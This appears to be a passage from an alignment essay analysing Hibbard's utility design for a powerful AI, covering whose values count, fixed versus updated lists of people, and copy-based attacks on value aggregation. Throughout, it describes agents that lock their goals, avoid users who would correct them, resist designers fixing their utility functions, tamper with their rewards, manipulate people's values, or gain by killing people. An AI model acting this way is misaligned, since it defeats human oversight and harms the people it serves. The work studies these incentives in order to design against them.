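They often will care. Suppose the two members want a child and would rate a future with one at 0.95 and 0.9, while the child would have a fairly ordinary life and rate it 0.6. If the child counted, the average would fall from 0.85 to about 0.82, and an agent that maximised it would prevent the birth. With the fixed list, the average rises to 0.925, so the agent helps them have the child. The rule removes a reason to prevent births that the existing people want, as well as a reason to create people whom nobody asked for.

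The agent may also create new workers if they would make the members' lives better and the members do not mind how it obtained them. Its reason for creating them depends on what they do for the members, so that reason is no stronger if the workers are easy to satisfy.

The zeros for option C are assumptions about the two members' opinions. Both members are alive at h_m, so π_act can obtain their scores for a future in which they are dead, and they may give it any score. Someone who shares Tännsjö's hope that humans will step down might give a peaceful version of C a high score. If both members gave it more than 0.9, the agent would choose it.

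In a large population, the outcome depends on how many people hold such a view and on how good the alternative is. Suppose everyone rates the best future without replacement at 0.85, and each person rates replacement at either 1 or 0. Replacement wins on the plain average if more than 85% of people rate it at 1. On the concave average, which uses the square root, more than 92% must do so. If the best alternative were a miserable future that everyone rated at 0.3, the thresholds would fall to 30% and about 55%, so a minority could impose replacement on everyone else under the plain average. But an agent powerful enough to replace humanity could presumably offer existing people something better than 0.3, so the higher thresholds are more relevant.

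Hibbard relies on a similar judgement about what people want. In 2012 he argued that every sane human gives human extinction almost the lowest possible value, so the agent will too, and none of its actions will cause extinction. He also claimed that it will not do anything that a large majority abhors. Both claims depend on facts about the people in D and on the accuracy of the simulation. The first claim also does not cover option C when the newcomers are human, because humanity survives in that case. Existing people are then protected by the low score that most of them would give to their own removal.

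### Each anchor on its own

Hibbard fixes two things at h_m, the list and the values. Neither is enough alone.

Equation 7.8 fixes only the list of people, since D is the list from time m but its members answer with the values they have in the future. The agent therefore gains nothing by creating people, but it can still raise the average, all the way to 1.0, by altering the members. Zinke's preference adjustment machine would do this if everyone on the list plugged in.

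Now suppose that the agent counts whoever is alive in the future but takes their values from h_m. For someone born later, equation 7.9 cannot produce a number. It requires a simulated person as of h_m to take the tour, and at h_m this person did not exist. A designer would have to fill the gap somehow, and each way of doing so leads to a different result:

- Leave newcomers out. The counted set then contains only people who were alive at h_m, so the designer has gone most of the way back to a fixed list. Existing people who die would still drop out, and the agent could gain by removing those with low scores.
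- Give newcomers a 0. Each birth then lowers the average. If the two people in option A had a child, it would fall from 0.85 to 0.57, unless the child made them much happier. The agent would have a reason to prevent births.
- Use the values newcomers have when they first exist. The agent can choose those values when it creates them, so the creation incentive returns in full.
- Let an existing person answer for each newcomer, as parents do for young children in Hibbard's design. The agent then gains by arranging births to people who are already satisfied. If the person at 0.9 had three children and answered 0.9 for each, the average would rise from 0.85 to 0.88. It could approach 0.9 but never pass it.

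The fixed list removes the agent's gain from adding people, whatever values it gives them, while value anchoring removes its gain from changing the people already on the list. Value anchoring also makes the fixed list the natural choice, because only people alive at h_m have values at h_m to consult.

### What value anchoring does not prevent

An agent that judges everything by people's earlier values gains nothing from altering their standards for their own sake. It may still end up changing people, or stopping them from changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines the single-person version, which it calls the initial reward objective. The AI maximises

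R_θ0(step 1) + R_θ0(step 2) + … ,

where θ0 is the person's state of mind at the start and R_θ0 is how the person in that state values each step.

If Bob rejects conspiracy theories when this AI starts, it leaves him alone. If he already believes them, it keeps showing him conspiracy material, and if he later stops believing them, it tries to convert him back. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a patient who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might encourage those patterns in the same way, even if the patient would later have questioned them. The paper calls this lock-in.

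The AI can also push people away from their original values. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. By his initial values, the best plan is to make him a poet and keep him writing, even though he then rates every step at −10. The paper shows that results like this can be arbitrarily bad by people's later standards.

Hibbard's design gives some protection against Derek's fate. The simulated Derek at h_m tours the future rather than applying a fixed score to "being a poet", so he may lower his rating if he sees himself miserable at his desk. Whether he lowers it depends on how much he cares about his later happiness compared with his ambition. The tour helps Bob the believer less, because he would see himself still believing and approve.

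One alternative is to give later values some weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from experiences that would transform those values. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that someone whose values change over time should choose by a weighted combination of past, present and future ones. Pettigrew's advice is for a person making a choice, though, and an AI that can alter people could exploit the weights. Suppose people would rate an unaltered future at 0.85 both now and later, and an altered one at 0.3 now but 1.0 once altered. If the agent gives later values a weight of w and current values a weight of 1 − w, the altered future scores 0.3 + 0.7w, which is higher than 0.85 when w is above about 0.79. If people minded the alteration less and rated it at 0.7 now, a weight just above one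 half would be enough.

The choice of moment also matters because people's answers fluctuate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that moral preferences are unstable over time, and argues that a designer needs to know why they changed before deciding which to follow. A later answer may reflect fuller deliberation, or it may be a change that the AI should ignore. Hibbard expects averaging over many people to filter out individual inconsistencies. That is plausible for random variation, since high and low answers offset each other. But if a war or a wave of panic had shifted everybody's answers in the same direction just before h_m, averaging would not remove the shift, and value anchoring would preserve it.

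### One's own life or the whole world

So far we have assumed that members of D judge entire futures, including what happens to other people, but Hibbard's text is ambiguous about this. His notation suggests that person d judges only h_d(z′), the history of d's own interactions with his or her surroundings, which he calls "d's recent experience" when explaining equation 7.7. A few pages later, when explaining equation 7.9, he has the same person explore "the world of z'" and give a value for that world. Both descriptions are already in the 2012 paper.

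Other passages favour the wider reading. Hibbard says that people's values may be selfish or altruistic, and gives avoiding catastrophes to humanity as an example of a value many people share. In his shorter descriptions from 2015 and 2019, simulated people assign values to worlds or futures, with no mention of their own experience. He probably intends the wider reading, but the equations do not settle it, because h_d(z′) is the thing being judged throughout.

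The difference affects how the agent uses its power to create people. Suppose it could make the two members slightly better off by creating ten miserable workers on a distant island, whom the members would never meet or hear about. If members judge only their own experience, the workers' misery cannot lower the score, so the agent creates them. If members tour the whole world, they can find the island, and the agent won't create the workers if the members care enough about what they see. Making the workers easy to satisfy doesn't directly raise the agent's score on either reading. On the wider reading, however, the agent may have a reason to make them happy, because the members would prefer it.

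The readings also differ about futures in which a member of D has died. On the broader reading, the member as of h_m can still be shown the world of 2300 and evaluate it. On the narrower reading, a member who has died by then has no recent experience to judge, and Hibbard does not say what h_d(z′) would contain. His rule that the dead score 0 does not help, because it covers people who are dead when the agent asks them, and everyone in D is alive at h_m. The agent would need a further rule for such cases. Without one, it could not distinguish between futures once the last member had died.

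## Updating the list as people are born and die

After a century or so, a list of the people alive at h_m will consist almost entirely of dead people and omit nearly everyone living by then. A moving-date rule avoids this by updating the counted set from time to time. But an agent can foresee that an update will change how it acts, so it may have a reason to interfere with the update.

### Why an agent would lock its list

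After rejecting U, which counts everyone who exists in a history, Dai considered a second function:

U′(h) = the sum of u_i(h) over every person i alive at the time of the decision

An agent that maximises U′ gains nothing by creating people, because they are not alive when it decides. But births and deaths keep changing the function, which makes the agent time-inconsistent: its aims at one time conflict with those it will have later. Dai argued that an AI able to examine and rewrite itself would immediately replace U′ with

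U″(h) = the sum of u_i(h) over every person i alive at T0

where T0 is the moment of the rewrite. U″ is a fixed-list rule. An agent built to keep its list up to date would therefore stop updating it at the first opportunity.

Suppose Ann and Ben are alive now, and Cleo will be born next year. If the agent locks its list today, it will continue to serve only Ann and Ben, but if it adds people as they are born, it will serve Cleo too from next year.

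| Choice today | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Sum on today's list | Sum on next year's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the list | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Leave it open | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Locking the list scores higher by today's list, which the agent uses when it chooses, even though leaving the list open scores higher by next year's. Both results hold whether utilities are combined by the average, the minimum or the concave average.

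The result does not depend on these particular numbers. If the agent locks the list, its later choices will be the best available for Ann and Ben. Leaving the list open would make it choose what is best for a different group, which cannot be better for Ann and Ben. Ann and Ben's affection for Cleo doesn't change this, because a locked agent would still help her as much as they wanted it to.

The result would be different if they also cared whether Cleo counted, and not only about what happened to her. They might think it unfair to exclude her and give a lower rating to any future in which the agent did so. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which analyses agents whose goals can change while they run, has to rule out such cases by assuming that the agent's goal concerns only the state of the world, not which goals the agent will have later.

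Economists have studied a similar problem in governments. *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (Calvo and Obstfeld, 1988) showed that some ways of adding up the welfare of people with limited lifespans produce time-inconsistent plans. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) describe a simple case where a new generation is born every period and lives for two. Each government cares only about the generations then alive, so today's government gives no weight to people born next period, but the next government will care about them. The next government will therefore save more and give less to the old than today's government would want. If today's government cannot control those future transfers, it can still distort investment now to change its successor's income.

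An agent could do the same without changing its own code. If its designers made it impossible to lock the list, it could spend resources on Ann and Ben before Cleo arrived, or commit itself to projects that would be hard to abandon.

How much the agent would gain depends on how far ahead it looks. If each year counts 1% less than the year before and the next update is 20 years away, 82% of the total weight falls after the update. With a discount of 10% a year, only 12% does. The slight discount that Hibbard prefers therefore gives the later list more weight than a steeper one would.

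### Porter's objection

In a comment on Dai's post, Mitchell Porter objected that an AI would have to be "badly programmed" to make the switch. U′ changes with time, whereas U″ keeps the value that U′ had at one moment, so over time they give different utilities to the same future. An AI that was maximising U′ would have no reason to adopt U″. Porter added that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

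The phrase is ambiguous, but Dai's definition makes clear that U′ scores an entire history by the utilities of the people alive when the agent decides. At T0, U′ and U″ count the same people, so they give every history the same score. They differ only at later decisions, and the agent gains by switching to U″ because the switch changes those decisions. The agent would lock its list even if programmers implemented U′ correctly.

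Porter's remark about utility over time suggests a different function, which judges each step by the people alive at that step:

W(h) = the score of step 1 from the people alive at step 1 + the score of step 2 from the people alive at step 2 + …

W is a single fixed function, so an agent that maximises it has the same aim at every decision and no reason to lock anything in. But the agent's actions at step 1 affect who is alive at step 2. If it creates ten perfectly satisfied people, they will raise the score of every later step. W therefore removes the time inconsistency but brings back the creation incentive that reference times were meant to remove.

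*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar choice for an agent that can rewrite its own utility function. If the agent judges the future by whatever function it will have then, its best policy is to install one that gives every outcome the maximum utility of 1. In the paper's example, a chess program does this through a bug in its text interface, and then gets maximum utility whether or not it wins. If the agent instead judges the future by its current function and foresees the effects of rewriting itself, it keeps that function.

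Keeping the current function is good only if that function is right. As Everitt and colleagues point out, such an agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its function. If it learns its values by revising the function, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. A birth also revises U′, so an agent using U′ has the same incentive to stop the revisions.

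### Planning as if nothing will change

The agent could also use today's list but plan as if all its later choices would serve today's list too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this in a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks until a visit to the user corrects it to favour diamonds. An agent that foresees how the correction will change its behaviour avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that ignores this effect has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds as its designers intended.

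An agent of this kind that used a list of people would have no reason to lock the list or prevent Cleo's birth, because it would not expect her birth to change its actions. It would also gain nothing by creating satisfied people, since it judges every future by today's list. The planning equations in chapter 7 of Hibbard's book, read literally, describe such an agent, because they calculate every later action as the one that maximises today's function.

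The drawback is that the agent plans using a false prediction about itself. It may spend years building something for Ann and Ben that it will tear down once Cleo counts, just as the agent in the grid world might pile up rocks and later clear them away. It also has no reason to protect the updating mechanism. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind is indifferent to modifying itself, and they warn that it may damage itself by accident.

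| Whose scores count | What the agent expects of its later choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Today's list, for the whole future | They will serve later lists | It gains by locking the list or controlling births |
| Each later list, for its own time | They will serve later lists | It gains by creating satisfied people |
| Today's list, for the whole future | They will serve today's list | It gains by neither, but plans badly |

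### Preventing and shaping births

Even if the designers stop an agent that uses U′ from locking its list, the agent still gains by influencing who will be on the next one. If it prevents Cleo's birth, Ann and Ben get 0.9 each instead of 0.6. It will not do this if they want a child enough to accept the loss, but it will prevent the births of other people's children if Ann and Ben don't care about them.

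If the birth goes ahead, the agent has a reason to influence what Cleo wants. A child who shared all of Ann and Ben's preferences, or who rated every history the same, could join the list without drawing the agent away from serving Ann and Ben. The moving-date rule therefore gives the agent a reason to make newcomers easy to satisfy, even though their satisfaction adds nothing to today's score.

This is weaker than the creation incentive, which rewards the agent for creating as many satisfied people as possible. Under U′, a newcomer who makes no demands is only as good for Ann and Ben as no newcomer. The agent would prefer a small or undemanding future population, unless current members wanted something else.

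### Writing the update into the agent

Hibbard wants the agent to update because human values will change, and he thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI to run the world by outdated ones. But his Proposition 8.1 shows that an ideal agent with unlimited computing resources will not choose to modify its utility function, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues strengthened the result by dropping that condition and showing that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications.

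Hibbard makes the update part of the agent's definition. At set intervals, perhaps at every time step, π_act would learn a new model of the world, learn people's current values and redefine its utility function. It would do this whether or not the update maximised utility under the current function. Proposition 8.1 does not apply, because it covers only changes that the agent chooses in order to maximise utility.

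Hibbard's equations do not redefine D, but he suggests that it could be redefined at each update to consist of those whom the previous members judged by consensus to be human. This would let in beings created by novel means who deserve to have their values represented. He doesn't say what counts as a consensus. If it means unanimity, one member can keep out anybody, including an ordinary baby. A majority rule would let a large group of newcomers take control of all later admissions. In the earlier example, where an agent neglects two people and creates ten others, the newcomers would hold ten of the twelve votes once admitted.

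The members may also vote strategically. Barbera, Maschler and Shalev (1998) studied societies that elect their own new members and let everyone who joins vote in later elections. Members may delay admitting someone they like who would vote differently from them, or hurry to admit someone they dislike whose vote they need. Hibbard's members would decide only whether someone is human, and they might do so honestly, but each admission would reduce their own influence. In the same example, each original member's share of the average would fall from one half to one twelfth.

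Consensus admission makes it harder for an agent to fill D with easily satisfied people, because the existing members can refuse them. But the test is poorly suited to this danger, since ten engineered people who wanted very little might still be plainly human and pass. The vote also takes place after the agent has acted, so the agent could try to change the members' minds before they vote. Value anchoring does not prevent this, because it protects only opinions that people held before the agent acted.

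Relearning people's values has a similar weakness, because an agent that updates every twenty years will learn its new values from people it has had twenty years to influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that periodic retraining may not undo lock-in, since someone whom a system has already influenced may ask to stay that way.

Hibbard acknowledges in chapter 6 that writing the update into the agent's definition does not remove the agent's motive to avoid it. An agent might calculate that it could achieve more utility under its current function by eliminating the updates, just as an agent maximising utility under a constraint will choose actions that remove the constraint. He calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition.

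### Learning the update from experience

Chapter 8 of Hibbard's book proposes a different agent, π_self, to deal with this inconsistency. The agent works out how people would rate what followed each of its past actions, and learns to predict that rating for its next action. It doesn't calculate every future step in advance.

The designer has to decide whose ratings to use, and Hibbard sees a dilemma:

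- Use the people of one date for every past action, and move that date forward as time passes. The agent then cannot learn that it gains by altering people. But its choices assume a constant date while its definition keeps moving the date, so it may try to stop the movement.
- Use the people as they were just before each action. The agent then learns that the standard changes over time, and its definition no longer contradicts its choices. But it can gain by altering people, because the altered people will rate its later actions.

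Hibbard takes the second option and adds a filter. For each past action, the agent compares two ratings of everything that followed, one from people as they were just before the action and one from people at a later time n:

δ(n) = rating by people at time n − rating by people just before the action

If δ is positive, the later people are easier to please. Hibbard offers three tests and says that a designer must choose one. The strictest requires that δ never be positive. The second requires that the sum of δ's values not exceed zero. The third also uses a sum but gives more weight to later values, so a change that persists is more likely to fail. An action that fails the chosen test gets a value of 0.

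Hibbard intends the filter to catch the creation of easily pleased people as well as changes to existing ones. It can do so only if the later rating includes the new people. Suppose the agent neglects two people and creates ten others. The original two rate the result at 0.2, while the average rating across all twelve is 0.87. The difference, δ, is 0.67, so the action fails the filter.

But the filter gives the wrong answer for Ann, Ben and Cleo. If the agent leaves its list open, Ann and Ben rate the result at 0.6, and including Cleo's 0.9 raises the average to 0.7. δ is 0.1 from her birth onwards, so leaving the list open fails all three tests and scores 0. If the agent locks the list, Ann and Ben rate the result at 0.9, and including Cleo's 0.1 lowers the average to 0.63. δ is then negative, so locking the list passes and keeps its 0.9. The filter cannot distinguish a newcomer who is satisfied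 because she wants little from one who is satisfied because the agent served her well.

Even without the filter, locking would have the higher value, 0.9 against 0.6, because the people alive just before the action supply the rating. If π_self learned to predict this correctly, it would have the same reason as Dai's agent to lock its list. Hibbard's design removes the contradiction between the agent's assumption that the date is constant and a definition that moves the date, but the conflict between present and future members remains.

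In Section 8.7, Hibbard considers how to keep the design's intention stable. He constructs a simple utility function in which the people alive one step earlier rate each step, and any history that fails the filter gets a 0. Proposition 8.1 applies to this function, so an ideal agent would not choose to change it. The function is close to W with a filter added, and like W, it is stable because one formula already contains all the later changes of membership. Its resistance to the creation incentive therefore depends entirely on the filter.

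Hibbard has no such proof for π_self, which has limited resources and is part of the world it acts on. He would exclude actions that explicitly modify its program. But it could build another machine to perform "brain surgery" on it, and he accepts that no simple filter could block every indirect route. The designers would instead have to remove the agent's motive to modify itself. He recommends estimating and minimizing the probability that the agent will depart from its intended design.

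One way to remove the motive is to use a list that the agent cannot affect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that maximises the reward function its users would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The equivalent here would be to count the people who would have been alive under that policy. But small changes in people's lives affect who has children with whom, and when. After a few generations, the list would consist mostly of people who never existed and would omit most of the people actually alive.

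### When members die

Deaths make the agent time-inconsistent even if nobody is born. Suppose Ann wants an old forest to survive and Ben would mildly prefer farmland. While both are alive, the agent protects the forest. If Ann is removed from the list when she dies, the agent will then clear it. Ann rates that future low today, so while she is still on the list, the agent has a reason to prevent itself from clearing the forest later.

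How the agent treats the dead also affects whether it gains by killing. Suppose it scores a future using the ratings of the people on its list at that time, and three members would rate the future at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The table shows what happens if the dissatisfied member dies and the other two ratings stay the same.

| Outcome for the dissatisfied member | Sum | Average | Minimum | Concave average |
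|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Dies and leaves the list | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Dies and scores 0 | 1.7 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.61 |

If dead people are removed from the list, the death raises every score except the sum. If they stay on it with a utility of 0, the death lowers every score, which is why Hibbard chooses the 0.

Hibbard also considers removing people from D only after they have died, just before the agent calculates its next action. He says this would not lead the agent to cause deaths. That is right if the agent judges futures by its current list, because a member it plans to kill is still on that list. But an agent that maximises its future scores would foresee the removal and gain from it. Hibbard's own objection is that the removal would be another part of the definition that conflicts with the agent's choices.

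Because his rule covers only people who are dead when the agent asks for their opinion, what it does depends on when the agent asks:

- The agent asks everyone as they were at h_m. The rule then never applies, and only the members' own ratings of a future discourage the agent from killing any of them.
- The agent cares about ratings that people will give later. Anyone who dies before then scores 0, so the agent loses whatever they would have contributed.
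- The agent asks people as they are now, and a member has already died. That person gives every future a 0, which has no effect on the agent's choice between futures with the same list. Removing the person would lead to the same choice.
- The agent doesn't know whether a member is still alive. It averages over the possibilities, so if there is a 40% chance that a missing sailor is dead, a rating of 0.9 counts as 0.54.

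Scoring dead members 0 does not protect everyone equally. Killing a member lowers the sum only by the score that member would have had, so the least satisfied people have the least protection. Suppose the third member scores 0.1, and the resources that keep them alive could raise the other two from 0.9 to 0.96 and from 0.8 to 0.87. If we leave aside what the other two would think of the killing, the sum rises from 1.8 to 1.83. Applying a concave function to each score before summing helps prevent this. With the square root, the death subtracts 0.32 and the improvements add only 0.07, so the agent lets the third member live.

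If births can add people to the list, keeping the dead on it can also let the birth of someone with low utility raise the average. Suppose two members are alive at 0.9 and 0.8, and eight dead members score 0. The average is 0.17, so creating someone at 0.3 raises it to 0.18. Without the dead on the list, the same birth would lower the average from 0.85 to 0.67. As the dead accumulate, almost any new person will be above the average, and an agent that maximises future averages will behave more and more like one that maximises the sum.

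Designers could add a separate penalty for deaths. In a comment on Dai's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a large penalty, along with a rule that the AI consider only its effect on people's current utility functions. JustinShovelain asked what would stop the AI from immediately locking in those functions. Another reader, arbimote, asked about a person the AI freezes to save their life. A frozen person has no current utility function, so the AI could disregard them. Armstrong conceded that the idea did not work as he had hoped.

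Hibbard's formula also gives no answer for the frozen person, because it divides by the probability that a person replies in time, which is zero for someone who is frozen. If the agent instead counts the person as dead until someone revives them, freezing them looks no better in the meantime than letting them die. It would make more sense to let a guardian answer, as Hibbard does for young children.

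Christian Szegedy proposed a stricter rule that ranks options first by how much wrongful killing they involve and only then by people's preferences. Nick_Tarleton replied that tiny differences in the probability of killing would then override everything else. People drive to the shops for convenience even though driving carries some risk of death, and an agent following this rule could never accept such a trade.

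### Why the minimum rule breaks down

Hibbard prefers the concave average to the minimum partly because the minimum handles death badly. If the member at 0.1 in the same group of three dies, the agent must either remove this person from the list or give them some score x.

If the dead person's score x is 0, the minimum is 0 in every future, so the agent cannot choose between them. If x is 0.1, the person's last score, the minimum can never rise above 0.1, so the agent has no reason to help the other two unless one of them would otherwise fall below 0.1. If x is higher than 0.1, the death raises the minimum, so the agent gains by causing it. Removing the person from the list is worse still, because the minimum jumps to 0.8.

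No score x for a dead person avoids both problems. A score at or below their last one permanently holds the minimum down, and a higher one rewards killing them. With the concave average, a dead member's 0 lowers the total by a fixed amount, and the agent can still raise it by helping the living.

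## Gaming the list before the date is reached

A fixed list stops the agent from adding people after the reference time, but it doesn't stop anyone else from acting earlier. People who know the date is coming can try to change who will be alive when it arrives, and the list then makes their gains permanent.

### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

In 2010 Dai wrote a short story about such an attack. Its target is an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what existing humans would agree on wanting if they knew and understood more. Everyone alive gets equal weight, which Yudkowsky considers fair. The story is set in 2045, a week before the AI starts. Dr. Evil has lost the race to build an AI first, but he can turn a scan of his brain into software, called an upload. He expects the AI to count uploads as human, so he decides to make a trillion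 copies of himself.

His computers have room for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. The AI might treat identical copies as a single person, so he gives each copy a different experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have nearly everything in common, so the compressed archive just fits.

If c copies join n other people, the others' share of the total weight is n / (n + c). With eight billion others and a trillion copies, this is

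8 billion / 1,008 billion ≈ 0.8%.

Eight billion copies would have been enough for half of the total.

The same attack would work on the sum, the average and the concave average. Suppose the copies rate one future at 0.9 and another at 1, while everyone else rates the first at 1 and the second at 0. The concave average, with the square root, is about 0.95 for the first future and 0.99 for the second, so the agent chooses the one Dr. Evil wants. Copying doesn't change the minimum, because a trillion equal ratings have the same minimum as one. But the minimum already lets one person paralyse the agent, so Dr. Evil would not need copies to do that.

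Some readers doubted that the attack would succeed. One objected that a man who wants to rule the world would be creating a trillion rivals. That is true if each copy wants to be the ruler himself, since only one can be, but not if they all want something that doesn't depend on which copy gets it, such as a world covered in statues of Dr. Evil. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that copying an AI with this second kind of goal produces a population of identically motivated agents.

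Another reader thought that Dr. Evil might stop being evil once the AI had worked out what he would want on reflection, but designers can hardly rely on that. A better defence is that CEV, unlike Hibbard's average, requires wishes to cohere across humanity, so it may not simply follow the majority.

Hibbard's design resists an archive of stored copies, because a stored file cannot talk to a surrogate or reply to a question in time. The copies are in the same position as the frozen person in the discussion of Dai's earlier post. But if the designers let guardians answer for frozen people, Dr. Evil could claim to be the guardian of a trillion copies. He could also run the copies, if he had enough hardware.

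People could also carry out the attack more slowly, by having children instead of creating uploads. Parents answer for young children in Hibbard's design, so a couple with four young children controls six places on the list, while a childless couple controls two. Governments already try to influence the relative size of groups. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives fertility policies and forced sterilisation as examples.

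### Killing people before the count

Dr. Evil could also kill everyone who disagrees with him. Suppose one billion of the world's eight billion people support a plan and the rest oppose it. The supporters can become half of the population by adding six billion copies of themselves or by killing six billion opponents. Hibbard's rule that dead members score 0 would not protect the victims, because people who die before the reference time never become members.

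Baum thinks laws against murder may limit this kind of attack, and that generally only states kill on the necessary scale. He imagines one country that invests in AI research and another that invests in weapons. The first builds an AI to serve the values of everyone alive. The second then kills the first country's population, and the AI follows the values of those who remain. The attackers might also miscalculate. Governments considered nuclear war for several decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker too.

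A fixed list would defeat this attack if the attack came after the reference time, since the victims would stay on the list. But a reference time in the future gives the second country a reason to attack before then, and the more powerful the AI, the stronger that reason.

### Choosing an earlier date

Designers could respond by moving the date into the past. If the AI counts the people who were alive in 2000, Dr. Evil cannot add anyone to the list in 2045 or remove anyone by killing them. For people who had since died, the AI would have to reconstruct their values from whatever records they left.

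A contributor to the discussion of Dai's story asked why 2000 would be fairer than 1900. Some groups grew faster than others in between, so a count in 2000 gives them more weight. Suppose two peoples each numbered one million in 1900, and by 2000 one had grown to four million while the other had stayed the same. Moving the date from 1900 to 2000 raises the larger people's share from 50% to 80%. The same question arises about 1900 and any date before it. This leaves open why those earlier gains should be more legitimate than Dr. Evil's.

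Baum points out that Indigenous peoples might be a large majority in the Americas today if the genocide against them had not happened, although diseases from Africa and Eurasia make the effect hard to quantify. He says that an AI that ignores this history in effect accepts that "might makes right". Ignoring it may also affect what the AI does, because Indigenous peoples tend to place more intrinsic value on nonhumans and future generations.

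The regress shows that there is no date when every group had its fair share, but a reference date can still serve the more modest aim of preventing manipulation. Nobody in 1950 had children in order to influence an AI's utility function, so a count from 1950 would not reward anyone for doing so. Dr. Evil's copies differ from earlier population growth because he made them only to be counted. To exclude them, the date only has to be earlier than when people began acting with the count in mind.

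That still requires someone to decide what counts as manipulation. Baum argues that designers cannot leave either this decision or the question of who has standing to society's combined values. One of Dai's readers suggested letting a small group of moral philosophers set the rules for weighting everyone else. Another asked who would choose the philosophers, and jokingly proposed an even smaller group.

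It also matters when people learn the date, because anyone who knows it in advance can create new people before it arrives. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft*, imagines a wealthy AI called Robo-Elon who makes a million duplicates of himself just in time to register for an election, or on the day before a census. An eighteen-year waiting period seems excessive for minds that are already adult, and a seven-year one would only delay the duplicates' votes. Limiting each AI to one duplication a year would still let the population double annually and grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

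A secret date makes copying less attractive if copies are expensive to maintain. If the date is equally likely to fall on any day in a ten-year period, a copy that exists for one day has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of counting. But Dr. Evil can cheaply keep his archive for all ten years. Secrecy also gives an advantage to insiders who know the date. One reader considered running CEV in secret and announcing it afterwards, but admitted that, as a member of the public, they would suspect any organisation that did so.

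Nobody can change who was alive on a past date, but designers can compare several past dates and choose the one that favours their own group. In Baum's terms, they could pick an ethically defensible option for an indefensible reason. The date must also be hard to predict. If everyone knows that the AI will count the people alive ten years before its launch, anyone who can foresee the launch can prepare for the count. A past date also excludes everyone born since, so an AI that started in 2045 with a list from 2000 would leave out everybody under about 45.

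With a moving-date rule, attackers get a new opportunity at every update, and they can spend the intervening years preparing for it.

### Changing how much each mind counts

Dai's readers also proposed keeping the date and changing the weights. One suggested giving less weight to minds that resemble others, so that all the Dr. Evils together would count for slightly more than one person. A simple way to do this is to measure the similarity s(i, j) of every two minds, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and set

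weight of i = 1 / (the sum of s(i, j) over every mind j, including i).

Two identical minds, with no others around, would get half a vote each.

Suppose two copies of Dr. Evil have a similarity of 0.99, and any other two minds have a similarity of 0.01. The trillion copies then have a combined weight of about 1.01, as hoped. But each ordinary person has a similarity of 0.01 to every copy, which raises the sum of that person's similarities from about 80 million to about 10 billion. The combined weight of everyone else therefore falls from 100 to 0.8, and Dr. Evil still has 56% of the total.

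Treating any similarity below some threshold as 0 would prevent this. Dr. Evil would then have to make his copies different enough to fall below the threshold while keeping the goals he cares about. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among uploads, similarly says that a rule requiring copies to diverge by a certain percentage would be too easy to "hack".

Grouping also penalises people for agreeing. If 90 people share an outlook and ten others each have a different one, giving each outlook one vote cuts the majority's share from 90% to 9%. One of Dai's readers compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a fringe movement would have almost as much influence as the Democrats.

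Another proposal is to weight people by their hours of distinct experience. Suppose the eight billion others have lived for 40 years on average, which makes 320 billion years. If each copy of Dr. Evil has one new hour of experience, the copies add about 114 million years, or 0.04% of the total. He would have to run them for much longer to dominate the count: with a year of new experience each, they would have 76% of the total.

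This rule discourages copying, but it gives an 80-year-old four times the weight of a 20-year-old. It also favours anyone who can afford to run quickly. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would accumulate as much experience in a year as twelve people do in 80-year lives.

A contributor to *Ideas wanted* suggested pooling experience instead. Everyone would send some of their memories to a composite representative, and similar memories could be merged. Copying yourself would then add almost nothing. But if a million people had lost a child, their memories might be merged too, so the number who had suffered this loss would hardly matter.

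Weights could also depend on how much computing time each mind is likely to use. Dr. Evil's archive would then count for nothing if nobody was going to run it. The reader who proposed this conceded that it would still favour people who can afford more computing power. Slow minds would also lose influence, and Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who runs at a tenth of human speed should have a tenth of a vote.

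If each history's weights depend on how long minds run in that history, an agent that controls the computers can also raise its average by running satisfied minds for longer and shutting down dissatisfied ones. The creation incentive then returns in another form, even though the list never changes. To avoid this, designers would have to fix the weights at the reference time, using a forecast that the agent could not affect.

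Several readers considered consulting all the human minds that could exist instead of those that do. Copies would then make no difference. But unless the rule counts every possible utility function, it needs a definition of a human mind. It could include all possible minds within some distance of a prototype, but whoever chose the prototype could largely determine the result. Using the average of existing minds would avoid that choice but let Dr. Evil sway the result again, because more than 99% of the minds averaged would be his. A prototype fixed in advance would stop him but exclude real people whose minds differed too much from it.

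The simplest protection against copying is to make copies share a vote with their creator. Shulman and Bostrom mention this as one option, and expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would then share the one vote he started with.

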